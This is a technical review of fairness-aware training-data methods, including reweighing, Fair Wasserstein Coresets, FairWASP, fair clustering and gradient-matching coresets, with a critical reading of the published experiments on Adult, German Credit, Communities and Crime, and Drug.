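Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, give each training example a weight that depends only on its group and its label:

weight = P(group) · P(label) / P(group, label).

The numerator is the share of the data that the combination would have if group and label were independent. The denominator is the share it actually has. For the loan data this gives:

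| | Applicants | Expected if independent | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, group A | 400 | 360 | 0.9 |
| Refused, group A | 400 | 440 | 1.1 |
| Approved, group B | 50 | 90 | 1.8 |
| Refused, group B | 150 | 110 | 0.73 |

These weights give both groups an approval rate of 45% and leave each group's total weight and the overall approval rate unchanged.

Kamiran and Calders also propose two alternatives. Massaging changes labels. In the loan data, it would approve 40 refused members of group B and refuse 40 approved members of group A, which again gives a 45% approval rate in both groups. It picks these 80 people by ranking everyone with a preliminary classifier and choosing those nearest the border between approval and refusal. Preferential sampling, which suits learning algorithms that cannot use weights, keeps the labels and duplicates or removes people near the border until every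 combination of group and label has its expected size.

The argument for all three is that a classifier trained on data without discrimination is "likely" to discriminate less. Kamiran and Calders, who use that word, support the claim with experiments but don't prove it.

### What the weights do to a classifier

In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) show that when a logistic regression uses the group as a feature, reweighing multiplies the odds of approval by the same factor for everyone in a group. In the loan data the factor is 1.8/0.73, or about 2.45, for group B and 0.9/1.1, or about 0.82, for group A. A classifier that approves everyone above 50% therefore approves members of B whose unweighted estimate exceeds 29% and members of A whose unweighted estimate exceeds 55%. The result holds for large samples and a model of the right form. The smaller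 group gets the larger shift because the overall approval rate is closer to the larger group's rate.

Equal label rates in the weighted data do not guarantee equal approval rates, because the new cut-offs change decisions only for applicants whose estimates lie between the old and new cut-offs. In the earlier example, the lender's only rule is a limit on debts of 50% of income. A classifier that copies this rule makes no mistakes on the training data, so its training loss is practically zero whatever the weights are. It keeps the full 25-point gap in approval rates, although the weighted label rates are equal.

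In simulations by Ionescu and colleagues, which repeated each set-up 3,000 times, reweighing only about halved the gap in positive predictions, from 4.1 to 2.1 percentage points in one case and from 3.8 to 1.7 in another. When the event to predict was more common in the minority group (13.5% against 10%), the classifier missed 36.8% of that group's cases after reweighing, up from 30.7%, or 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. About three quarters of the apparent improvement in the gap between miss rates came from the classifier missing more minority cases. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, so a check of accuracy alone would not reveal this.

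The labels in these simulations were accurate. Where prejudice has lowered a group's recorded rate, raising its predictions may correct an error instead.

### The objective and the constraint

Reweighing also distorts the other features in the data, and its formula does not limit how much. If the approved members of group B have higher incomes than the refused ones, giving the approved members a weight of 1.8 makes the group's average income look higher than it is.

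FWC limits how far the summary can differ from the full data, using the Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest total of probability mass multiplied by distance moved that turns one distribution into the other. Suppose three people are at 0 and one is at 10, and a summary puts half its weight at each place. A quarter of the mass has to move 10 units, so the distance is 2.5.

Xiong and colleagues look for m synthetic applicants, each with a group, a label and features, and for weights that add up to m. The points and weights should

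minimise W(weighted subset, full data)

subject to (1 − ε) · t(y) ≤ rate(y | g) ≤ (1 + ε) · t(y) for every group g and every label y.

Here rate(y | g) is the weighted share of group g's points that have label y, and t(y) is a target rate, for example the rate in the full data. The rate is a ratio of two sums of weights, which would be awkward to optimise, but multiplying through by the denominator removes the ratio:

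(1 − ε) · t(y) · θ(g) ≤ θ(g, y) ≤ (1 + ε) · t(y) · θ(g),

where θ(g) is the total weight of group g's points and θ(g, y) the total weight of those with label y. These inequalities are linear in the weights. Two groups and two labels give eight of them.

Take the proportional subset of 100 applicants, with ε = 0.1 and a target approval rate of 45%. Approval rates must lie between 40.5% and 49.5%. (The limits on the refusal rate allow 39.5% to 50.5%, so they do not bind.) If each group keeps its total weight and the weights change as little as possible, group B rises to the bottom of the range and group A falls to the top:

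| | Points | Total weight | Weight per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, group A | 40 | 39.6 | 0.99 |
| Refused, group A | 40 | 40.4 | 1.01 |
| Approved, group B | 5 | 8.1 | 1.62 |
| Refused, group B | 15 | 11.9 | 0.79 |

A gap of 9 percentage points remains. The overall approval rate rises from 45% to 47.7%, because group B gains more approvals than group A loses.

The user chooses the target rate, which determines which group's weights must change. A target of 50% would allow rates from 45% to 55%. Group A would then keep its weights, and the approved points of group B would each get a weight of 1.8.

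The assumption that each group keeps its total weight is mine to justify only by simplicity, so 

it is worth seeing what happens without it. The constraint governs rates within groups and does not fix the size of a group. Counting 77 refused members of group B as refused members of group A would also satisfy it: B's approval rate becomes 50/123, or 40.7%, and A's becomes 400/877, or 45.6%. Group B would then carry 12% of the weight instead of 20%. The plan in the table changes the labels of only 35 people per 1,000, so it is cheaper unless a change of group costs less than about 45% of a change of label, with the accompanying changes in features included. That depends on how the user scales the columns. A further linear constraint on each group's total weight would rule the problem out.

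### The algorithm

Optimising the groups, labels, features and weights of all the synthetic points at once would be hard. Xiong and colleagues simplify the problem by fixing the group and label of every point in advance:

1. Give the m points the same mix of groups and labels as the full data, here 40, 40, 5 and 15, and choose starting features, for example with k-means.
2. Keep the points where they are and find the cheapest way to assign all 1,000 applicants to them that satisfies the constraint. The weight of a point is the number of applicants it receives, scaled so that the weights add up to m.
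3. Move each point to the centre of the applicants it has received, leaving its group and label alone. With squared distances the centre is the mean. If distances add up the differences in each feature, it is the median of each feature.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the points stop moving.

The first step, fixing the combinations of group and label, is partly justified. Any solution with 100 points has an equally good counterpart with 400 points, in which each set of features appears once with every combination. Fixing the combinations is therefore harmless if the user accepts four times as many points. With only 100, the proportional mix may not be the best one, and five points may be too few to represent the approved members of group B once they stand for 8.1% of the data.

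Step 2 is a linear program with one unknown for each pair of applicant and point, or 100,000 for the loan data. Its dual problem has at most eight unknowns, one multiplier for each inequality. The multipliers adjust distances in much the same way as in Prabhu and colleagues' analysis of clustering with fixed sizes. They reduce the distance to points with a label that a group needs more of and increase the distance to the others, and each applicant goes to the point with the lowest adjusted distance. Since the adjustment is the same for all points with the same group and label, the algorithm only needs to store each applicant's nearest point in each of the four combinations. A cutting-plane method then finds the multipliers. It tries a set of values, checks how far the resulting assignment violates each inequality, and uses the result to discard part of the remaining range.

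In the loan example, the discount sends a refused member of group B to an approved point if that point is only slightly further away than the nearest refused one. The approved points of group B therefore stand for 81 applicants, the 50 whom the lender approved and the 31 refused ones whose reassignment added the least distance. This is close to massaging, but it selects applicants by distance instead of a classifier's ranking. Unlike FWC, reweighing keeps every applicant's features and label together. In FWC, the approved points move towards the refused applicants assigned to them, so the training data no longer follow the lender's old rule exactly.

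Without the constraint, all prices are zero and every applicant goes to the nearest point. Steps 2 and 3 then become Lloyd's algorithm, the standard heuristic for k-means, except that each centre has a fixed group and label, which count towards the distance. Lloyd's algorithm alternates between assigning applicants to the nearest centre and moving each centre to the mean of its applicants. If a difference in group or label adds so much distance that no applicant is assigned to a centre with a different group or label, the result is a separate k-means clustering for each of the four combinations of group and label.

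The weights are necessary even without any concern for fairness. Yin, Liu and Wang (2026) point out in *EMS Coreset* that k-means centres with equal weights distort the data, because k-means puts relatively too many centres in sparse regions. With a single feature and many centres, a region eight times as dense gets only twice as many centres per unit of length. Weighting the centres corrects this, so an analyst who trains on the synthetic points without their weights distorts the data as well as losing the balance between groups.

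### FairWASP, which reweights the original people

FWC adapts the solver for step 2 from *FairWASP* (Xiong, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2023). FairWASP finds weights for the original records that satisfy nearly the same constraint as FWC and minimise the Wasserstein distance to the unweighted data. It does not create synthetic people or shrink the data. Because the points stay fixed, it only has to solve one linear program.

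The weights are whole numbers because each person's mass goes to a single record. A weight of 0 deletes a record and a weight of 2 duplicates it, so any learning algorithm can train on the result. In group B, the method deletes refused applicants who closely resemble approved ones and duplicates their approved neighbours, much as preferential sampling does. It doesn't change anyone's recorded label or features, which matters in finance and health care, where altering customer or patient records may be illegal.

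Xiong and colleagues prove that whole-number weights do as well as fractional ones, provided that no person is indifferent between two records at the optimal prices. They expect this condition to hold almost always in practice. But when a constraint binds, somebody is often indifferent at the optimal price. FairWASP's lower limit is t/(1 + ε), or 40.9% for the loan data, so if group B has a total weight of 200, its approved applicants need a weight of at least 81.8. Whole-number weights must either raise this to 82 or change the group's total weight. The resulting loss is tiny, because a linear program of this form has an optimal solution that splits at most one person per binding constraint.

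A variant compares the groups' label rates with each other instead of with a fixed target. If every group's rate is within a factor of √(1 + ε) of some common rate, any two groups' rates are within a factor of 1 + ε of each other, so the variant searches for the common rate that gives the smallest Wasserstein distance to the full data.

### Running time and convergence

FairWASP computes the distance between every pair of records, which means 164 million distances for 12,800 people. It solved every problem up to that size within 5 seconds, while two commercial solvers took more than an hour on problems with more than 10,000 people. In each round, FWC computes n · m distances, the same order of work as k-means, and does additional work that grows with n and the square of the number of group-and-label combinations.

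The number of rounds has no such bound. With 250 synthetic points and 25 features, Xiong and colleagues report runtimes of 10 seconds for 5,000 people, 17 minutes for 100,000 and nearly 14 hours for a million, so the last tenfold increase in data took almost fifty times as long. Lloyd's algorithm can also need very many rounds, and in practice users cap the number.

Each round can only improve the objective. Write cost(X, P) for the cost of assignment P when the points are at X. Step 3 moves the points from X to X′ with the assignment P fixed, and step 2 then finds the best assignment P′ for the new positions, so

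cost(X′, P′) ≤ cost(X′, P) ≤ cost(X, P).

If the best position of each point is unique, the second inequality is strict whenever a point moves. No assignment can then recur, and since there are finitely many assignments, the algorithm stops. The result is only a local minimum, and as with k-means, a different start may lead to a better one.

On three of four datasets, with ε = 0.01, the reported distance to the full data grew as the subset grew from 5% to 20%. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to the strict constraint. But replacing each point in a 5% subset with four copies that share its weight gives a 20% subset with the same distance and label rates. The best achievable distance therefore cannot grow, apart from rounding effects, so either the algorithm stopped at poor solutions or the table has an error.

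### From the subset to the classifier

The theoretical link to classifiers is that the Wasserstein distance limits how much the average of a smooth function can differ between two datasets. Call f Lipschitz with constant L if moving by a distance r changes its value by at most L · r. Let P(i, j) be the share of the total mass that the best transport plan moves from person zᵢ to synthetic point sⱼ. The difference between the two averages is

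Σ P(i, j) · (f(zᵢ) − f(sⱼ)) ≤ L · Σ P(i, j) · d(zᵢ, sⱼ) = L · W.

A classifier's score is such a function. For logistic regression, L is a quarter of the length of the coefficient vector, since the logistic curve has a maximum slope of 1/4. Xiong and colleagues extend the bound to neural networks with ReLU units, with an L that depends on the network's weights. If the training loss itself is Lipschitz in features and label, with the same L for every classifier considered, then by the argument from the first section, the best classifier on the subset has a loss on the full data at most 2 · L · W above the optimum.

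The bound is weak in practice. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so a bound above 1 is uninformative. The distances that Xiong and colleagues report exceed 1 on all four datasets, so the bound gives no guarantee for a classifier with L = 1. On the two datasets with unscaled sums of money, the distances range from hundreds of thousands into the millions.

Better scaling would leave two other limits. The bound covers average scores, but demographic parity concerns decisions, and a tiny change in score can turn a refusal into an approval. The bound also covers only the average over everybody. If no mass moves between groups, the average for group B, which has a fifth of the weight, can change by up to five times the bound, and the average for a group with 1% of the weight by up to a hundred times.

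Closeness to the full data also works against the method's purpose, because a subset at zero distance would reproduce the lender's gap of 25 points. With group totals fixed and ε = 0.1, at least 35 of every 1,000 applicants must change label, so the distance cannot reach zero however many synthetic points there are. Any gain in fairness has to come from the part of the distance that the constraint forces, and the Wasserstein bound does not help predict how large that gain is.

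The constraint itself applies to the labels of the training points. *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints*, a 2026 paper on training sequences of simple classifiers, draws the distinction clearly for weights of this kind: 

a limit on them restricts a weighted average over training examples, and whether predictions become fairer is a question that the paper leaves to experiment, with no formal guarantee. A network flexible enough to fit all 100 synthetic points has practically zero loss under any positive weights, so the weights that meet the constraint may hardly affect it. In the experiments by Xiong and colleagues, a smaller ε mostly went with a smaller gap in the classifier's decisions, but they call the exact connection an open question.

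Fair Wasserstein Coresets proves that the distance between the subset and the population behind the data is at most the distance between the subset and the data plus a term of order n^(−1/d), where n is the number of people in the data and d is the number of dimensions. With 25 dimensions, halving that term takes about 34 million times as many people. The subset's label rates also match the population's to within a relative error of ε/ρ plus a sampling error, where ρ is the frequency of the rarest label. For the loan data, ε/ρ is 0.1/0.45, or 22%. There is no finite-sample bound for a classifier trained on the subset, because the usual theory assumes independent random examples and the synthetic points depend on one another by construction.

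The points can also be unrealistic. Averaging a renter and a homeowner gives a home-ownership value of one half, and if the data form a ring, a mean can fall in the empty middle. FWC can instead restrict the synthetic features to those of real applicants, so step 3 picks the best one.

### Later work

*Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment* (2026) still lists FWC as the example of fair coresets built on optimal transport, the theory behind the Wasserstein distance. Later papers have improved on different parts of the method. *FairReweighing* (2025) extends reweighing to numerical outcomes and to continuous attributes such as age by estimating densities instead of counting group members. It targets a criterion related to equalized odds, and its guarantee again concerns the training data.

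On the transport side, Yin and colleagues replace the assignment of each person to one point with a split among all points. Point j gets a share proportional to

ωⱼ · exp(−cⱼ/λ),

where ωⱼ is the point's weight, cⱼ the cost of reaching it and λ a smoothing parameter. With two equally weighted points at costs 1 and 2, a person splits 73% to 27% when λ = 1 and goes almost entirely to the nearer point when λ = 0.1. Each point then moves to the weighted mean of what it has received, and its new weight is its average share. These steps need no linear program, and the method ran over 100 times faster than earlier transport-based coresets that follow gradients. It has no fairness constraint. Its weights simply follow the data, so on the loan records they would carry the lender's unequal approval rates into the subset.

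## Whether fairly clustered subsets train fairer classifiers

The case for using fair clustering to prepare training data has three steps:

1. Every cluster has the same mix of groups as the full data.
2. A subset drawn from the clusters therefore has that mix too.
3. A classifier trained on the subset therefore treats the groups alike.

Fair clustering produces clusters whose group proportions stay within set bounds. Whether a subset drawn from those clusters has similar proportions depends on how it is drawn. Even if it does, a classifier trained on it won't necessarily be fairer.

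### From balanced clusters to a balanced subset

If the subset consists of the cluster centres, they may all come from one group, as in the four-point example. Suppose instead that the 1,000 loan applicants fall into ten clusters of 100, each with 20 members of group B, and an analyst draws 10 people at random from each cluster. The subset then contains 20 members of B on average, with a standard deviation of 3.8. A plain random draw of 100 applicants has the same average and standard deviation, so balancing the clusters has not improved the subset's group balance.

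Ordinary clusters can control a sample's group counts better than fair clusters. If eight clusters held only members of A and two held only members of B, drawing ten people from each cluster would give exactly 80 from A and 20 from B. Drawing from clusters makes the group counts vary less only when the clusters differ in their mix of groups, and fair clustering removes that difference. To get exact shares, the analyst has to draw a fixed number from each group, which works just as well without balanced clusters.

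### Group shares and label rates

Suppose the subset contains 80 members of A and 20 of B. The 20 could all be refused applicants, as with quotas on centres. Random draws within each group reproduce the lender's approval rates on average, so a classifier that learns such a subset well will tend to repeat the 25-point gap. The gap comes from the labels, while the group mix affects how many examples the classifier gets from each group, and so how accurately it can classify that group's members.

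Suppose the two groups are equal in size and a fairlet pairs an approved member of A with a refused member of B. The algorithm paired them because their records are similar, so the lender may have treated similar people differently. To compress the pair into one training example, someone has to choose its group and label.

| Replacement for the pair | Effect on the training data |
|---|---|
| The member of A, approved, with weight 2 | A refused member of B becomes an approved member of A |
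| The member of B, refused, with weight 2 | An approved member of A becomes a refused member of B |
| Either one at random, with weight 2 | Right on average, so the lender's gap remains |
| One point from each group, both with the same label | No gap within the pair, but no compression either, and one label contradicts the record |

The balance requirement gives no reason to prefer any of these options. The last one resembles massaging, and it requires deciding whether the lender was wrong to refuse one applicant or wrong to approve the other.

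Such fairlets are unavoidable in the loan data. With the mix of the full data, each of the 200 fairlets has one member of B and four of A. In 150 of them the member of B was refused. The 400 refused members of A can fill all four A places in at most 100 of those, so at least 50 fairlets contain a refused member of B and an approved member of A. If A's refusals were spread at random across the fairlets, about 141 fairlets would. A majority vote within each fairlet mostly follows A's labels, because the label of B's member changes the result only when the other four split two against two. If the member of B represents each fairlet, as in the procedure described earlier, the training set has 200 members of B and nobody from A.

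### Clusters as the classifier's only input

Chierichetti and colleagues had a different use in mind. They wanted to keep all the data and add each person's cluster number as a feature. In one narrow version of this, balanced clusters do lead to equal treatment. Suppose a classifier sees nothing except the cluster number, so that it approves or refuses whole clusters. If every cluster is exactly 20% B and the approved clusters hold S people, the approval rates are

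- group B: 0.2 · S/200 = S/1,000
- group A: 0.8 · S/800 = S/1,000

This satisfies demographic parity regardless of what the classifier has learned. Looser bounds weaken the result. If B's share of each cluster can range from 15% to 25%, the approved clusters could hold 500 people, 125 of them from B. The approval rates would then be 62.5% for B and 46.9% for A, a gap of nearly 16 points, which is the largest the bounds allow.

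The guarantee no longer holds if the classifier also uses income or debts, because it can then treat members of the same cluster differently. The guarantee also covers only people who were in the data. Fair clustering doesn't specify how to assign new applicants to clusters, and assigning them to the nearest centre can bring the imbalance back.

*FARE* (2022) uses a decision tree, trained with fairness in mind, to turn each record into a simpler representation. A statistical procedure then gives an upper limit on the unfairness of any classifier trained on those representations. The tree applies the same rule to new records as to old ones, but the classifier can't use any detail the tree leaves out.

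Equal group shares can also hide effects of the protected attribute that cancel each other out. *Fair Clustering: A Causal Perspective* (2023) reports a test of balanced clustering, with two clusters, on census records (the Adult dataset) and on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending. The overall difference between the groups in cluster membership was near zero, but small direct and indirect effects remained. A direct effect means that changing a person's group and nothing else would change their cluster.

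### The main experiment

Xiong and colleagues ran the main direct test of whether these subsets train fairer classifiers, as part of their work on Fair Wasserstein Coresets (FWC), which choose synthetic points and weights with nearly equal label rates. They used four public datasets:

- **Adult:** about 49,000 people from the 1994 US census; the classifier predicts whether someone earns over $50,000, and the protected attribute is sex.
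- **German Credit:** 1,000 credit decisions by a German bank, again with sex as the protected attribute.
- **Communities and Crime:** about 2,000 US communities. The label records whether violent crime is above the mean, and the two groups are communities with a Black population share above or below the median.
- **Drug:** 1,885 people; the label records whether someone has ever used cannabis, and the protected attribute is sex.

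For each dataset, they made subsets of 5%, 10% and 20% of the data (0.5%, 1% and 2% for Adult), trained a small neural network with one hidden layer on each, and tested it on held-out records. The network could see the protected attribute. They repeated everything ten times with different splits.

The baselines included the fast fairlets of Backurs and colleagues, combined with either k-means or k-medoids (which uses real data points as centres), and a coreset for individually fair clustering, which aims to give every person a representative within a set distance. The rest, which ignore groups, were a k-median coreset, k-means, k-medoids and a uniform random sample.

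The first number in each cell below is the demographic disparity, the gap in percentage points between the two groups' rates of positive predictions. The second is the AUC, the probability that the network scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Method | Adult | German Credit | Communities and Crime | Drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
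| FWC, ε = 0.01 | 2 / 0.67 | 3 / 0.67 | 13 / 0.83 | 5 / 0.79 |
| FWC, ε = 0.05 | 7 / 0.75 | 2 / 0.64 | 15 / 0.84 | 6 / 0.80 |
| FWC, ε = 0.1 | 6 / 0.70 | 3 / 0.66 | 16 / 0.85 | 8 / 0.80 |
| Fairlets, k-means | – | 1 / 0.57 | 38 / 0.90 | 16 / 0.80 |
| Fairlets, k-medoids | – | 4 / 0.60 | 24 / 0.86 | 10 / 0.76 |
| Individually fair coreset | 8 / 0.73 | 5 / 0.65 | 39 / 0.88 | 21 / 0.81 |
| k-median coreset | 12 / 0.72 | 7 / 0.66 | 45 / 0.91 | 16 / 0.76 |
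| k-means | 8 / 0.68 | 0 / 0.51 | 40 / 0.91 | 15 / 0.81 |
| k-medoids | 8 / 0.71 | 5 / 0.60 | 28 / 0.88 | 12 / 0.80 |
| Uniform sample | 12 / 0.71 | 7 / 0.69 | 45 / 0.89 | 14 / 0.78 |

Fairlets have no result on Adult because the program needed more than the machine's 32 gigabytes of memory.

Balancing the clusters with fairlets had no detectable effect on the disparity in the classifier's decisions. In all six comparisons between a clustering method with fairlets and the same method without them, the disparities differed by at most 4 points, and in two the fairlets did slightly worse. On Communities and Crime, the disparities of the two fairlet methods had standard deviations of 9 and 16 points across runs, so differences this small could easily be due to chance.

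FWC had a disparity of 13 to 16 points on Communities and Crime, compared with 24 to 45 for the competing methods, but its AUC was 0.01 to 0.08 lower. On Drug, it roughly halved the disparity with little or no loss of AUC.

### The rivals after a fairness correction

FWC equalises label rates and its rivals don't, so Xiong and colleagues also gave the rivals a pre-processing correction by Kamiran and Calders:

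| Corrected method | Adult | German Credit | Communities and Crime | Drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairlets, k-means | – | 2 / 0.60 | 23 / 0.87 | 12 / 0.82 |
| Fairlets, k-medoids | – | 4 / 0.59 | 11 / 0.81 | 9 / 0.76 |
| Individually fair coreset | 5 / 0.68 | 4 / 0.63 | 17 / 0.85 | 8 / 0.80 |
| k-median coreset | 4 / 0.69 | 1 / 0.60 | 23 / 0.85 | 10 / 0.79 |
| k-means | 6 / 0.66 | 2 / 0.53 | 23 / 0.88 | 9 / 0.82 |
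| k-medoids | 5 / 0.70 | 1 / 0.61 | 12 / 0.85 | 11 / 0.81 |
| Uniform sample | 4 / 0.68 | 3 / 0.68 | 29 / 0.88 | 6 / 0.79 |

Xiong and colleagues report that FWC reduced disparity by 53% on average relative to the uncorrected competing methods, and by 18% relative to the same methods with an older correction by Kamiran and Calders. Based on rounded figures, the average disparity over the four datasets was 16 points for the competing methods before the correction, 9 points after it, and 7 points for FWC. So the older correction accounts for most of the gain.

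FWC's remaining advantage varies by dataset. Its disparity, averaged over its three settings, was about a quarter below that of the corrected rivals on Communities and Crime and a third below on Drug, but no lower on Adult and German Credit. A corrected uniform sample, which takes almost no effort to draw, came within a point or two of FWC with ε = 0.01 on both disparity and AUC on every dataset except Communities and Crime. On that dataset, corrected k-medoids matched FWC, with a disparity of 12 points and an AUC of 0.85.

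### Weak points in the comparison

For each method, Xiong and colleagues show only the subset size with the best trade-off, which they measure as the distance from a perfect result:

√((1 − AUC)² + disparity²).

Picking the best of three noisy results makes every method look better. It helps FWC more when the comparison is whether any version of FWC is among the best, because FWC has three settings of ε and therefore nine chances, while each of the other methods has three.

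The distance is a questionable measure. A network that gives everybody the same answer has an AUC of 0.5 and no disparity, so its distance is 0.5. The network trained on all the Communities and Crime data has an AUC of 0.92 and a disparity of 45 points, and its distance of 0.46 is hardly better.

Some networks did give the same answer for every record. On German Credit, k-means has a disparity of 0 because its network learned nothing useful, and Xiong and colleagues attribute the large spread between runs on both German Credit and Adult to the same failure. On Adult, the network trained on all the available records reached an AUC of only 0.66, lower than on any of the uncorrected subsets above. More data should not make a working classifier worse. The features probably needed rescaling, since Adult includes large sums of money. Whatever the cause, the results on these two datasets are weak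 evidence about the subsets, so the comparison depends on Drug and on Communities and Crime.

The paper also does not explain how it assigned a group and label for training to k-means centres or to fairlets that combine several people. This is the hardest step in using fairlets, and a different rule could change those rows of the table.

Xiong and colleagues report numerical values for only one fairness measure. They checked equalized odds only by whether FWC lies on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other method beats it on both fairness and AUC. Across three settings and four datasets, FWC was on the frontier in 9 of 12 cases for demographic parity and in 4 of 12 for equalized odds, and none of those 4 were on the Drug dataset. Their constraint targets demographic parity, so they did not expect equalized odds to improve as well. The difference between the two measures matters to the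 people being judged. In simulations by Ionescu and colleagues, reweighing raised the miss rate of the group with more true cases by 6.1 percentage points when that group was the minority, but by only 2.0 points when it was the majority.

Another experiment helps explain where FWC's gain comes from. Xiong and colleagues added the synthetic points to the full training data instead of replacing it. The original records, with their unequal label rates, outnumbered the additions. The disparity changed by at most 3 points on every dataset, and on Drug it rose. When they removed sex from Drug's features, the added points reduced the disparity.

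### Subsets as examples in a prompt

Xiong and colleagues also tried FWC points as prompt examples for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, two OpenAI language models since replaced by newer ones. They turned 200 Adult records into sentences and asked the models whether each person earned over $50,000. The prompt contained no examples, 16 examples balanced by sex, or 16 weighted FWC points.

| Model | No examples | Balanced examples | FWC examples |
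|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 54% accurate, gap of 4 points | 58%, 2 points | 55%, 1 point |
| GPT-4 | 77% accurate, gap of 42 points | 74%, 33 points | 65%, 27 points |

The reported reductions in disparity, 75% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 35% for GPT-4, compare prompts containing FWC examples with prompts containing none. GPT-3.5 Turbo's disparity fell from 4 points to 1, with a standard deviation of 3, and the model was barely better than chance. GPT-4's disparity fell by 15 points and its accuracy by 11. Compared with ordinary balanced examples, FWC reduced disparity by another 6 points and accuracy by another 9.

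### Fairness methods and badly weighted baselines

The fall from 53% to 18% is one instance of a wider problem with baselines. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) studies training data whose group mix differs from that of the population where the classifier will be used. A classifier trained on too few members of a group does poorly when that group is common in practice. A fairness constraint can shift the classifier towards the underrepresented group, so it seems to raise accuracy when it has only corrected for the mix. The remedy is to correct the baseline's weights before comparing anything with it.

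The obvious correction gives each group its share of the target population, but this makes the estimate noisier. Let λ be the weight share of group B in training, and n_A and n_B the numbers of examples. The noise in their bound is proportional to

λ²/n_B + (1 − λ)²/n_A.

Suppose the lender moves to a region where half the applicants belong to group B. The noise term for the 1,000 records is 1/1,000 at the original share, λ = 0.2, and rises to 1/640 at λ = 0.5. The fully corrected data are therefore as noisy as 640 equally weighted records. A proportional subset of 100 people, corrected in the same way, is as noisy as 64.

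Too little correction has its own cost, an error that grows with the square of the distance between λ and the target share. Adding the two terms gives a best value in between:

λ* = (1 − γ) · target share + γ · training share.

The fraction γ grows when the minority group has few examples and shrinks when the groups need very different classifiers. If γ is one half in the loan example, λ* is 35%. Each member of B gets a weight of 1.75 and each member of A gets 0.81, which makes the weighted data as noisy as 877 equally weighted records. Since γ is hard to compute directly, Asiaee and Aryan suggest trying values from 0 to 1 and keeping the one that does best on validation data weighted to match the target population.

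In the main demonstration, women made up 5% of 1,000 training records from the Adult dataset and half of the test data. A classifier with a demographic parity penalty was 76.2% accurate, against 74.8% for the plain baseline, so the penalty seemed to improve accuracy. But the corrected baseline was 77.5% accurate, which meant the penalty had lowered accuracy by 1.3 points.

That 74.8% is hard to reconcile with another of their experiments, which had the same balanced target but only 1% women among 1,000 training records. The plain baseline reached 82.3% there, and the correction added 0.1 points. A worse mismatch should not produce a much better baseline. In their larger tests, where the mismatch was milder, the correction added 0.3 points on Adult and 1.6 on COMPAS, both with a training share of 10%. The critique is logically sound, but the effect it describes may often be small. Demographic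 parity had a larger effect, lowering accuracy on Adult by 4.6 points after the correction.

The critique applies most directly to competing subset methods whose points misrepresent the groups, such as unweighted k-means centres. It applies less to a uniform sample in the experiment by Xiong and colleagues, because the training and test records came from the same population and the sample has the right mix of groups on average.

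### Other work on tabular data

Direct tests on tabular data are scarce. *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment* lists only two applied works in its review of fairness-aware coresets: FWC and an extension of CoreTab by a group at Tel Aviv University. Hadar, Milo and Razmadze (2024) describe CoreTab in *Datamap-Driven Tabular Coreset Selection for Classifier Training*.

CoreTab fits a few small decision trees and treats their leaves as regions of the data. It keeps only a small sample of a large region where nearly everyone has the same label, but keeps the records in regions with mixed labels, where a classifier needs more examples. Hadar and colleagues describe a leaf with a tenth of all loan applicants, all refused, which a few records can represent. They judge the result by recall and precision. Hadar, Milo and Razmadze (2025), in *Interactive Coreset Selection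 for Tabular Data*, add an interface that shows which regions the method thinned out and lets users adjust the choice, with fairness as one of the reasons. The abstract reports no fairness measurements.

This kind of thinning can unintentionally change label rates. Suppose 100 of the 150 refused members of group B lie in one such region and the method keeps 10 of them. The subset then has 50 approved and 60 refused members of B, an approval rate of 45%, close to group A's 50%. But the 10 remaining records are all refusals, so a classifier trained on the subset will still refuse everyone in that region.

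## Guaranteeing the training loss of every group

Training a classifier means choosing parameters that make its training loss small. The loss is a sum of penalties, one for each record. In logistic regression the penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability the classifier gives the recorded outcome. An approved applicant adds 0.1 to the loss if the classifier gave approval a probability of 90%, and 2.3 if it gave 10%.

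Let fᵢ(w) be the penalty on record i when the classifier has parameters w, and let L(w) be the sum of these penalties over all records. A weighted subset S is a coreset for the training loss if, for every w, its weighted loss L_S(w) is within a factor of 1 ± ε of L(w). This is the definition from the first section, with a classifier's parameters in place of cluster centres. The best classifier on S therefore again has a loss on the full data at most (1 + ε)/(1 − ε) times the minimum.

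For some datasets no small coreset of this kind exists. Suppose the records lie on a circle and all have the same label. A straight line can separate any one record from the rest, and a very confident classifier that uses this line gets that record badly wrong and all the others right. Almost all of its loss comes from that record, so a subset without it has a loss near zero. Because this applies to each record, the coreset would have to contain every one. Small coresets do exist when every possible classifier gets a substantial share of the records wrong, which is more likely with noisy data about people.

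### Importance sampling and gradient matching

One way to build such a coreset is the importance sampling used for clustering. A record's sensitivity is now the largest share of the training loss it could account for under any classifier.

Gradient matching starts from the training process instead. Training changes the parameters in small steps, and the gradient, the vector of the loss's slopes, sets the direction of each step. If the weighted gradients of a subset add up to nearly the full gradient, training on the subset takes nearly the same steps. Mirzasoleiman, Bilmes and Leskovec (2019), in *Coresets for Data-efficient Training of Machine Learning Models*, turn this into a method called CRAIG. It assigns every record i to a chosen record j(i) and weights each chosen record by the number γⱼ of records assigned to it. By the triangle inequality,

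‖Σᵢ ∇fᵢ(w) − Σⱼ γⱼ ∇fⱼ(w)‖ ≤ Σᵢ ‖∇fᵢ(w) − ∇f_{j(i)}(w)‖.

The right-hand side is a k-median cost in which the points are gradients and the centres are the chosen records. For logistic regression and similar models, the gradients of two records with the same label differ by at most a constant times the distance between their features, for any w of limited length. CRAIG can therefore choose the subset before training begins. It repeatedly adds the record that lowers the sum most, until the sum falls below a target ε.

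At the best classifier for the subset, the subset's gradient is zero, so the full gradient has length at most ε. If the loss curves upwards by at least μ in every direction, that classifier lies within ε/μ of the best classifier for the full data. Mirzasoleiman and colleagues prove that training on the subset ends within 2ε/μ of the best classifier for the full data. It takes as many passes as training on the full data would, but each pass is shorter. They measured speed-ups of up to 6 times for logistic regression and 3 times for neural networks, and they note that in the worst case the subset may have to include nearly all the data.

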